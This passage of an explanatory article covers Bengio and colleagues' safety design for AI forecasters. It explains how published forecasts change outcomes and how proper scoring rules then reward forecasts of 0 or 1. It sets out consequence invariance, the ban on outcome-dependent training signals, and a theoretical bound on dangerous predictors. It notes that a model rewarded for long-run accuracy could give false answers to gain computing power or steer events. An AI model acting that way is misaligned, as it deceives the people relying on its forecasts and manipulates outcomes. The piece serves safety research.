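So far, the case for the method rests mainly on argument. In the interview, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment. The first would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on marked claims and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The second would fine-tune a larger existing model, which costs less but loses the mathematical guarantees. In early tests, his team found that most open-weight models' benchmark scores dropped after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because the models had overfitted the benchmarks. That makes it harder to tell whether the new training reduces a model's abilities. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

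### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it is about. If a trusted model predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives an event the probability

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The only forecast that matches its own consequence is p = 0.5. It also has the worst expected Brier score:

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Noise, q(1 − q) | Error, (p − q)² | Expected Brier score |
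| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Under a proper score, the true probability is the best forecast if that probability stays fixed, but here it changes with the forecast. Publishing 1 instead of 0.5 adds 0.04 in error but makes the event more predictable, which removes 0.09 of noise. Log loss has the same flaw. Its expected value is 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5 but only 0.665 for a forecast of about 0.165 or 0.835.

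Whether training exploits a forecast's effect on the event depends on how the builder uses the outcomes. Suppose the model publishes 0.9, the event happens 74% of the time, and the builder trains on those records as if the forecast had played no part. The next forecast is 0.74, the one after is 0.64, and the forecasts approach 0.5. Now suppose the builder instead publishes forecasts from many versions of the model and keeps the version with the best score. That choice rewards the forecast's effect on the event, so the winner will always forecast 0 or 1.

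Bengio warns that rewarding a model for long-run accuracy would make this worse. The model could gain from giving a false answer now if the answer led people to provide more computing power or made the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore ban any training signal that depends on the effects of publishing a prediction, including choosing between versions of a model by their scores in use. They call this property consequence invariance. The model still learns to predict the effects of forecasts, but through questions that fix the forecast in advance, such as "If the published forecast were 0.9, how likely would the event be?" The best answer in this example is 0.74. Proper scores work again for this question because the published forecast stays at 0.9 whatever the model answers. A separate program can then search for a forecast that equals the event's probability once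 that forecast is published, which in this case is 0.5.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, and sometimes more than one forecast would match the chance it produces. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning if the published forecast is at least 0.5 and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each match the resulting chance, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. They are equally accurate, but the choice between them will probably decide the election. Bengio and colleagues would leave that choice to explicit rules outside the model that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. If voters prefer the underdog instead, with the two chances reversed, no forecast matches the resulting chance. The closest is 0.5, which is off by 0.4. The system could publish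 0.5 or decline to answer.

The what-if questions are hard to answer well, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. If a forecaster has only published forecasts of 0.5, no record shows what would happen after one of 0.9. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases where forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

Bengio and colleagues also give consequence invariance a mathematical definition, which requires training to treat equally likely futures symmetrically. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecasts influence each step. A predictor that obeys the symmetry can't steer the marker toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally toward −5. But it could still steer the marker toward 0, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that the property is hard to test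 from a model's answers, and that the exact relation between the definition and the ban needs more study.

The ban also supports their main safety result, which has the form

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same loss, before training favors any of them, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards the harm. These are theoretical arguments, not measurements of R or C.

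Even under the ban, outcomes can enter a later training set as ordinary records, and it then matters whether those records include the earlier model's forecasts. For example, a model might publish a forecast of 100% for an event that then happens 80% of the time. If the records omit the forecast, the next model will learn to predict 80%, as if the forecast had no influence on the event.
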